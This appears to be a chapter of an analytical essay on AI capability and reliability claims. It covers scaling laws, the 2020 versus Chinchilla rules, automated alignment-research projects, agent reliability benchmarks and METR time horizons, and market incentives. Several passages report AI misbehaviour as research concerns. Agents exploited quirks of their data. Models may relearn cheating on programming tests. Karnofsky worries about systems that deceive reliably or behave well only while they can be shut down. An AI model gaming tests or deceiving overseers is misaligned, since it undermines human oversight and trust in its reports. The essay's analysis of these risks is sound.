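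"This method improves performance" is therefore usually a generic claim at best, and is often true only of the inventor's set-up. Some methods do hold up. SwiGLU and RMS normalisation, two of the small changes that helped in 2021, were part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues used as their baseline in 2026.

### Fitting and extrapolating a scaling law

Developers care especially about whether a method that works in small models will work in large ones, because they cannot afford to try every idea at full size. They make predictions using scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to the compute, or number of arithmetic operations, used to train it.

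To fit one, researchers train models of several sizes for various lengths of time and record the loss and compute of each. At each level of compute they keep only the best result. They then subtract an estimate of the irreducible loss, the part that no model could remove because nobody can predict text perfectly. What remains usually follows a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

Here C is the compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, and *a* and *b* are numbers that the researchers estimate from the data. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

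log(L − L∞) = log a − b·log C

The researchers fit a line to their points and extend it to the compute they plan to use. Gundlach and colleagues took the irreducible loss to be 1.9 and estimated *b* at 0.093 for transformers. With that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19% of the loss above 1.9.

The extension assumes that the line stays straight at scales where nobody has trained a model, and that the developer keeps the same kind of data and the same design. Gundlach and colleagues note that an earlier team, which used different data and split text into pieces differently, had found a *b* of 0.154. With that value, each tenfold increase would remove about 30% of the remaining loss, and a millionfold increase would remove 88%, compared with 72% under the other value.

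Scaling laws also show why a method's benefit can depend on scale. Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls with compute C as C^(−α), and a new method's falls faster, as C^(−β). To match the old method's loss at compute C, the new method needs compute proportional to C^(α/β). It therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(1 − α/β). If α is three-quarters of β, a 10,000-fold increase in C makes this factor ten times as large. If the exponents are equal, the factor is the same at every scale.

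Gundlach and colleagues found one advantage that stayed about constant with scale and another that grew. They trained a modern transformer and a "retro" one without four later refinements, at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The scaling exponents were nearly identical, so the refinements helped by about the same factor throughout that range. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the design language researchers commonly used before it, increased with performance. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

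The team wanted to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested. They then extended their fitted lines to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, and calculated a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to transformers and a total gain of about 3,360-fold.

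Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way to get that figure, since their largest transformer was about a fortieth of the size of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models. They acknowledge that a small change in the LSTM's exponent could change the multipliers, and that few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Their broader conclusion, that most of the gain they could explain came from changes whose value grows with scale, held when they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% either way.

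They also found that gains overlap. Combining the improvements they had tested raised efficiency 7.9-fold, but the rise would have been 21.7-fold if each improvement had kept its full effect. A method that improves performance when tested alone can therefore add much less to a system that already contains other methods.

### The 2020 rule and its revision

The compute in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues used scaling laws to recommend that the text grow more slowly than the model as compute increases. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Under their rule, known as Chinchilla scaling after one of their models, a developer with a hundred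 times the compute would train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text.

Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers traced the 2020 error to three features of the experiments. The models were small. The parameter counts left out the embeddings, the table that turns pieces of text into numbers, which tends to make up a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Every run also began with a warm-up of the same length, during which the learning rate rises gradually, and this takes up a larger share of a short run. These features would matter little for describing the runs themselves, but each can distort extrapolations to larger models.

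Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules lead to similar efficiency at the sizes Kaplan's team tested and increasingly different efficiency at larger ones. A developer who checked the 2020 rule with another small experiment would therefore have found little wrong with it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following that rule reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute. The estimate assumes that the 2022 rule is correct and that developers had been following the 2020 one, which is unclear for many models.

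### Working out the settings from theory

Developers have the same difficulty with hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. The best value for a small model is often wrong for a large one, and searching for the best value at full size costs too much. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at several sizes and fitted a smooth curve through the results. Using that curve beyond those sizes is again an extrapolation. Other researchers try to calculate how the settings should change with a network's width, the number of units in each layer.

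Consider a single unit that multiplies *n* inputs by weights and adds them up:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A step of simple gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ by −η·g·xᵢ, where η is the learning rate and *g* measures how the loss changes with *y*. So *y* changes by −η·g·(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²). If the inputs keep their typical size as the network widens, this sum grows in proportion to *n*. With the same learning rate and the same *g*, *y* changes ten times as much in a layer ten times as wide, which may make training unstable. Dividing this layer's learning rate by ten restores the original change.

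In a whole network, *g* also depends on the width, so the layers need different corrections. Maximal update parametrisation corrects each layer by setting its starting weights and learning rate so that training changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Researchers can then tune a narrow model, which takes less compute, and reuse the settings in a wide one.

This is close to what Dijkstra wanted, since it uses a system's structure to cover untested cases. But the mathematics describes what happens as the width becomes infinite, and real networks only approximate this. The best learning rate may also depend on the number of layers, the length of training and the data, which an argument about width alone doesn't address.

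### Testing at the target size

Developers can use methods that don't generalise. They try ideas in small models of several sizes, extrapolate the trends and drop the ideas that look poor. They then train a model of the size they want using the remaining ideas. If it scores well on the tests they care about, they don't yet need to know whether the same methods would help someone else's model or their own next one.

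This is a strong answer to the first version of the parity reply. The inventor of a method may make a sweeping claim about it, but a developer who wants one good model doesn't need the claim to be true, only useful enough for choosing which run to try next.

The final run shows only how well the finished model does, though. To learn whether the method helped, the developer would need a second run at the same size without it. For example, a model trained according to the 2020 rule could be very good, but its developer could not tell from its scores that a smaller model trained on more text would have done better for the same money.

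Repeating training runs to check a result takes a lot of compute. Each run at 1.2 billion parameters took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on a machine with eight AI chips, and each run at 3 billion took two machines about three days. They wanted to repeat four promising results at the smaller size, but the eight extra runs were beyond their budget. Leading developers train far larger models, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year. A result obtained at a given size therefore has to be extrapolated further each year to apply to the newest models.

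The approach works worst when the developer can afford only one final run. HybridNorm failed less than a tenth of the way through training, but another change, HyperConnections, trained normally for a while at 3 billion parameters and then broke down more than 40% of the way through. A developer who discovered this in the largest run of the year would probably have to start again, because the parameters would already have adapted to the changed design. That would waste a lot of money and time, but developers can usually recover from it more easily than from mistakenly believing that a dangerous system is safe.

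Developers who screen ideas on small models will also tend to discard some good ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose value grows with model size may barely help a small model, or even make it worse. Developers who discard such a method won't find out what they lost unless someone else tries it at full size.

Whether results from small experiments hold at larger scales affects how much automation can speed up capabilities research. If small experiments are a poor guide to large ones, AI agents that run ten times as many small experiments will produce much less than ten times the progress, because the large runs still take most of the compute. Agents might also make large runs more efficient or catch faults in them sooner, so this limit isn't fixed. Still, it is one reason to think an automated field would move more slowly than the ease of benchmark scoring suggests.

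### Methods for fixing alignment failures

Alignment researchers who propose a fix for a fault such as deception or flattery also want it to work on other tests and in larger models. Two projects that used AI agents as researchers have checked whether their fixes do.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

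The strong model in these experiments had only about 4 billion parameters, and the agents developed their methods on a single kind of task, judging which of two chat replies people would prefer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and worsened the results on code.

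The team then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The method uses the predictions the strong model makes before training on the task to decide which of the teacher's labels are probably wrong, and on the production data those predictions were too weak to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they got weak predictions because they asked only for a one-word choice between two answers.

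Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at production scale. Both accounts conclude that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. The summary suggests letting agents test their ideas on several datasets during the research.

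The later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took a similar approach. For each of its ten failures, five agents at a time proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single graphics processor. Each method's score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero unless the method improved all of them. An automatic check rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers withheld one more benchmark from the agents to test whether the gains were general.

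On all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Methods also kept their gains in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better than the untrained model in nearly all automated audits, in which an AI system plays out awkward conversations with the model. These results are better evidence of generality than many capability methods have. However, methods did not generalise when agents worked on only one benchmark. The increase in size is also modest, since most of the original models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters and none had more than 7 billion.

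For much larger models, the researchers had the agents search again at the new size. In the most ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could only create training data, and it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The 65% is probably slightly too high, because it is the best of many attempts to improve results on the same kind of audit used to score them.

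Anthropic describes the winning solution, which used about 2,400 training examples, as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison is uneven because the researchers optimised and measured only the ten failures. They caution that the result does not directly apply to a model's alignment as a whole.

The results of the two projects look much like the record on capabilities. A method that agents found on small models had no measurable effect on a production model, while a search run on the production model itself closed most of the gap to the released version's score. Alignment researchers can also test at the target size, as long as they have a score to measure methods by.

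The researchers in the later project did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, in which a model learns from rewards for success. If a developer stops a model from cheating and then spends weeks rewarding it for passing programming tests, it may learn to cheat again. The developer can repeat the audits after each stage of training, just as a capabilities team repeats its benchmarks, but some failures may appear only when an agent works for days at a time. The paper predicts that tests for these failures will be slow, and raises the concern that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities.

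Audits are also still a proxy for how a model behaves in real use. A capabilities team can often replace its proxies with a run at the target size, but an alignment team cannot safely do this for seriously harmful behaviour, as Bowkis and colleagues pointed out.

Agents also have no score to improve when nobody has written a benchmark for a failure, perhaps because it was too rare in weaker models to attract attention. One suggestion from the later project is to train a model to forecast such failures, using what each past generation of models revealed about the next. The forecaster would also have to work at a model size nobody has yet trained.

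## How reliable are AI agents, as measured?

The parity reply is most persuasive for AI agents, which people want to rely on repeatedly. Researchers can measure the gap between an agent's best and usual performance by giving it the same task many times.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures separate these kinds of success. Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k runs of a task, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all of them. The first is the probability that an existential claim about the runs is true, and the second is the same for a universal claim. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

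pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) is 99.97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 33%. Pass@5 is the relevant measure for a programmer who asks for five versions of a function and can recognise a good one, but an airline whose agent handles the same request from five customers needs pass^5.

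A tester can easily check a universal claim about five runs by doing all five. But the airline cares about later runs, and a claim about those is a rate claim, so it needs the same kind of evidence as any other rate claim.

The formulas also need care. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals p^k only when runs are independent, which they often aren't. There is a further difficulty when the 80% is an average over many tasks. Three agents with the same average can have very different results:

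| Agent with an 80% average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 99.97% | 33% |
| Always solves half the tasks and has a 60% chance on the others | 99.5% | 54% |
| Always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the others | 80% | 80% |

The last agent always succeeds on the tasks it can do, and running it again never helps with the others. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. It measures capability by the average success rate and reliability by the share of tasks solved on every run.

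Estimating pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k runs, takes more runs than people might expect. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeded in eight of ten trials, and estimates its pass^8 at 2.2%, although 0.8 to the power 8 is 16.8%. The lower figure is the chance that eight runs picked at random from those ten would all be successes. This method is right on average over many experiments, but it would have given 20% with nine successes and 100% with ten, so ten trials are too few to estimate pass^8 precisely.

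### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes only 37% of hundred-step tasks without a mistake, because the success rates of the steps multiply. To complete 99% of them, it would need to get each step right about 99.99% of the time.

If the 99% agent noticed and repaired half of its errors, it would finish about 61% of the tasks. All these figures assume that errors are independent. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and warns against simply multiplying the reliabilities of the parts together.

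For a given failure rate, clustered failures leave more chains of steps free of any failure, but they make checking less effective. Suppose one agent reviews another's work and each would miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 1% get past both, but if they have the same blind spots, as many as 10% could.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative for a simulated airline and can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the paper used only the remaining 26.

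Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also gave it five rewordings of each task, changed details such as date formats, and made its tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | Measures |
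|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
| Robustness | Success despite tool faults; despite changed formats; despite reworded requests |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how much harm the breaches do |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination because its confidence doesn't show users which tasks to check.

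Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of actions makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in more ways.

The measures changed by different amounts. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Most models already handled tool faults and changed formats well, though the tests covered only a narrow range of changes. Rewording a request did little harm to most leading models on τ-bench but caused marked drops for several on GAIA. An agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may start a different web search, and the error can grow with each step.

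Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and they tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones even though their average confidence had become more accurate.

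### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety separately, as one minus the product of the probability of a breach and the average severity of breaches. Minor breaches have a severity of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and serious ones 1.

An agent that commits a serious breach in 1% of tasks scores 0.99 for safety, and so does an agent that commits a minor one in 4%. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, either agent would lose only 0.0025 compared with an agent that never broke a rule. An average would hide the rare, severe failures that matter most, so the team treats any decline in safety as a breach of a fixed limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) applies similar reasoning to all the measures, keeping them separate and requiring testers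 to set minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

The team uses "safety" narrowly, to mean how often and how badly agents break operating rules. They did not test how agents handle deliberate attacks or whether an agent's goals match its users' wishes, and they warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing the wrong goal.

### How far to trust the finding

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and the team ran each with only one set of tools and instructions around the models. An AI model, GPT-4o, judged the safety of the runs and may have made mistakes. The choice of measures is partly subjective. The team also set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where they could, so developers who need a higher temperature for the best accuracy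 might see less consistency than the team measured.

The study's consistency score is another reason for caution. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency p, its score is (2p − 1)², so it gets 1 whether it succeeds on all five runs or fails on all five. If a new model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0% to 80%, the consistency score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36, even though pass^5 rises from 0 to about 33% and most customers would call the new model more dependable.

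*New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, explains that accuracy concerns how often an agent fails and reliability concerns how it fails, and that the team designed its reliability measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise them. This is useful for diagnosing a system, but it means the team's score can improve slowly while agents quickly get better at succeeding on every attempt. Pass^k is also worth checking because it measures that second kind of progress.

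The study's findings on discrimination and rewording don't depend on this feature of the consistency score, so they are better evidence that an agent's average success can rise without its users becoming better able to tell when to rely on it.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that making agents more capable would be enough to make them reliable if it brought perfect accuracy, because an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully report complete confidence every time. But they argue that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks and that harder benchmarks keep appearing.

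Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in how predictable their failures are. For example, two agents might each handle 90% of refund requests correctly. One always fails on refunds in foreign currencies, so the firm can send those to its staff. The other fails on a different tenth of requests each day, so the firm would have to check every request to catch the errors.

A more modest version of the objection is that 99% accuracy might be good enough even if the remaining errors are unpredictable. In their summary, the three researchers reply that for high-stakes autonomous work, accuracy would have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before. However, they acknowledge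 that a straight-line extension of the trend in their first draft would reach 100% reliability in three years.

Tests of this size are too small to show that an agent is 99.9% accurate, which means a failure rate of at most 0.1%. Even if an agent succeeded on all 130 runs (five runs of 26 tasks), the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 2.3%, and the true bound would be higher because repeated runs of one task are not independent. The 825 runs on GAIA would give an upper bound of about 0.4% at best.

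### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long each task typically takes them. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR staff check the runs for cheating. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a task takes a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Both horizons refer to human working time, which is usually several times longer than the agent takes.

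*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days.

Most reports of these results give the 50% figure, but few people would call an agent dependable if it fails half the time. How much shorter the 80% horizon should be depends on how failures arise. The simplest assumption is that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, just as a radioactive atom is equally likely to decay in each second. With a 50% horizon of h, its chance of completing a task of length t would then be:

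S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This equals 0.8 when t is about 0.32h, so the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's measured ratios are larger.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | about 6 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

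The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 come from METR's newer set of tasks, and the others come from the original set. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, copied the o3 and GPT-5 figures from METR's reports. The Opus 4.6 figures are probably somewhat too high, because METR published them in February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its calculations the next month.

At a 50% success rate, Opus 4.5 could do tasks about twice as long as GPT-5 could. At an 80% success rate, it could do tasks only two minutes longer. On these figures, someone choosing between them for work that needs an 80% success rate would have had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5, the newer model.

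### Why the ratio is so large

The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed the constant failure rate as a starting assumption, but gave it up after Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Hamilton used a more general formula, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the length of task an agent can manage. The risk of failure stays constant during a task if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated that κ is about 0.6 for AI agents and has changed little over the years. A κ of 0.6 would make the ratio of the two horizons about 6.6, close to the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

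For people, κ was about 0.37, which implies a ratio of about 21, so a large gap between the two horizons is not unique to AI. People who succeed on half of all day-long tasks will also fail some much shorter ones.

The gap for Opus 4.5 is harder to explain. Hamilton estimated that its κ was similar to other agents', and Ord says the gap puzzles him. Chance may explain part of it, since METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20 hours. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. An 80% horizon of 27 minutes lies in this range, so a small change in an agent's ability could move the estimate a long way.

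These uncertainties grow at higher levels of reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a κ of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR uses a different curve, which fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's. Ord reports that the 99% horizons from the two curves can differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

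METR's curve also averages over tasks on which an agent's success rate varies widely. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six runs for about a third of the tasks, failed on all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded on all six runs for fewer than 2% of them. So demonstrated and dependable ability coincided on many tasks, and a single success was a fairly good sign that GPT-5 would succeed again on the same task. But six successes in six runs are weak evidence of dependability by themselves, since an agent with a 61% success rate would manage that one time in twenty. A user with a new task also wouldn't know in advance which group it belonged to.

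### Whether agents are becoming more dependable

METR reports that the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, agents are succeeding four times in five on longer and longer tasks, which is progress in reliability in any ordinary sense. The trend is also more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could, however, shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

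Evidence from real work also shows improvement, from a lower starting point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These averages don't show how often an agent would succeed again on the same task.

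Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people have read too much into METR's chart. He writes that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predicted. He is mainly criticizing forecasts, and agents could still be improving steadily. But his argument suggests that an 80% horizon from tidy, automatically scored tasks overstates how dependable an agent will be in an office.

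METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its November update is titled in part *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and the rest of the title describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that needs judgement. The models also designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

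Agents can therefore succeed more often, and on longer tasks, without becoming much better at recognising their own failures or handling reworded requests. A firm that reviews every result may care mostly about the success rate, but one that acts on the agent's output without review also needs to know when the agent will fail.

### What a claim of dependability needs

If an agent's success rate and its dependability can change independently, a claim that it is dependable needs direct evidence. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it defines failure, describes the conditions of use and comes with evidence gathered under those conditions. These conditions correspond to D in a rate claim, but Pan and colleagues include the agent's tools, its permissions and the ways its surroundings may change, as well as the requests it will receive.

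The definition of failure can raise or lower measured reliability. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer reached by unsound reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may go wrong next time. They would count it as a success if an agent recognised that it lacked the evidence to answer and passed the question to a person. Ordinary benchmarks usually score both cases the opposite way.

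This partly supports the parity reply, since one good run can't provide such evidence. But the claim is still about a failure rate, and a firm that tolerates a rate of 10% needs only 29 trials without a failure.

The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts of a system whenever they change its model, prompt, tools or workflow. A firm that needs 99.9% reliability and wants the latest model would have to repeat its roughly 3,000 trials with each upgrade, or show that the earlier results still apply.

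## Do buyers demand a guarantee or accept occasional failure?

The view that reliability claims can tolerate some failures depends partly on what customers will buy. If they will pay for systems that occasionally fail, sellers need only make claims about how often failures happen, which a few hundred trials may support. If customers won't hand over work until a system almost never fails, sellers will need much the same kind of evidence as safety researchers, and commercial spending may fund some of the safety research.

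### The market argument

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who later joined OpenAI, argued in 2023 that customers would push AI companies towards reliability. He was debating Karnofsky in the comments on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He expected customers to care much more about reliability and safety than about new abilities once AI tools had to do real work. A software firm, he wrote, gets more use from a system that dependably writes 100-line routines without bugs than from one that writes 10,000-line programs with subtle mistakes. Programmers already review each other's code and run automated tests because they want a program that stays dependable as it grows, even if this slows them down.

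Barak also thought that a single disaster could ruin a seller, which would give AI companies a selfish reason to be careful. After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company's self-driving division never really recovered, and Uber sold it in 2020. But Barak accepted that regulators might have to stop firms from making a quick profit while other people bore the harm.

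The argument is strongest for agents. If an agent's failures are unpredictable, checking all its results can take nearly as long as doing the work, which removes much of the reason for buying it. The problem gets worse with longer tasks, since errors accumulate and nobody is watching for them. To sell an agent that does a week's work alone, a company has to know how the agent behaves in situations nobody tested, which safety researchers also want to know.

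Karnofsky agreed that commercial incentives would reduce some of the risk, but he worried that they would weaken before the need for safety did. Customers reward sellers for fixing the failures that customers notice. A system that only appears to do what they want will sell as well as one that does, until the difference shows. Commercial pressure is therefore good at removing embarrassing chatbot replies but poor at finding a system that behaves well only while people can shut it down. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky's default picture of how people might stumble into catastrophe begins with early commercial applications.

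Barak has since moved partly towards this view. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he wrote that safety will become critical to usefulness as models act more on their own, but that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for anyone to rely on them. Aviation took decades to become safe, even though everyone had good reason to want safe flights.

### What each extra nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in "nines", so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Barak and Karnofsky disagreed about how hard it would be for AI systems to gain more nines.

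Barak compared AI systems with randomised algorithms, which make some random choices and sometimes give a wrong answer. If such an algorithm is right at least two-thirds of the time on every question, then running it *k* times and taking the majority answer gives a chance of error of at most e^(−k/18), by a standard bound. Cutting that bound tenfold takes about 41 more runs.

Neural networks have not improved in this way. Barak wrote that when developers multiply the compute by *k*, the error falls only by a factor of about k^α, where α is less than one. Each extra nine of reliability, which is a tenfold cut in error, then takes 10^(1/α) times as much compute. That is 100 times as much if α is 0.5 and about 2,000 times as much if α is 0.3. He concluded that AI systems would do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before they reached 99.9% reliability on the tasks of 2023.

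Running a language model many times and taking a vote reduces errors only if the model makes different mistakes on different runs, and a model that misreads a clause in a contract may misread it every time. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, and two drafts of a letter rarely match.

The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons suggests that models have become capable of impressive feats faster than they have become dependable. But nobody has published how often recent models fail at tasks that GPT-4 could only sometimes do, which would test Barak's forecast directly.

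Karnofsky replied that people are unreliable too. They get important things right by putting in more effort, consulting each other and following procedures, and AI systems might learn to do the same. He also saw a risk in this, because a system that almost never makes mistakes could also deceive people almost without fail. Barak thought such careful deception would take a noticeable amount of extra computation. Karnofsky doubted it, since people hide their intentions with simple rules, such as being nice except in the rare situation where hostility would work.

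If Karnofsky is right, the reliability that customers pay for does not always make AI safer. An agent that never loses a file is a better product, but it is also more dangerous if its goals are bad.

### What sellers promise

AI companies have found hundreds of millions of users without guaranteeing correct answers. In its consumer terms of late 2024, OpenAI warned that output might be inaccurate and told users to evaluate it before relying on it, with human review where appropriate. It also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that providers of commercial chatbots commonly tell users that their systems make mistakes and recommend checking the responses.

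Firms that build products on a model often sign a service-level agreement, under which the provider compensates them if the service falls short. These customers have demanded and got guarantees, but usually for uptime rather than for correct answers. Microsoft, for example, has promised 99.9% availability for the OpenAI models it hosts, with credits on the customer's bill if it misses the target. A model that answered every request promptly but wrongly would still meet that target.

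Some sellers take on part of the risk of failure. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at 99 cents for each customer query it resolved, with no charge for queries it passed to staff, so buyers didn't need to know the agent's success rate in advance. However, Intercom also counted a query as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so it would have charged 99 cents even when a customer left believing a wrong answer.

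Courts have begun to decide who pays when a chatbot gives a wrong answer. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

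The tribunal ruled against Air Canada because the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. Reasonable care is a much lower standard than never being wrong. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum is tiny for an airline, which could pay many such claims and still save money by automating its customer service. But the ruling leaves the firm that deploys a model responsible to its customers for errors that the model's supplier may have disclaimed in its own terms.

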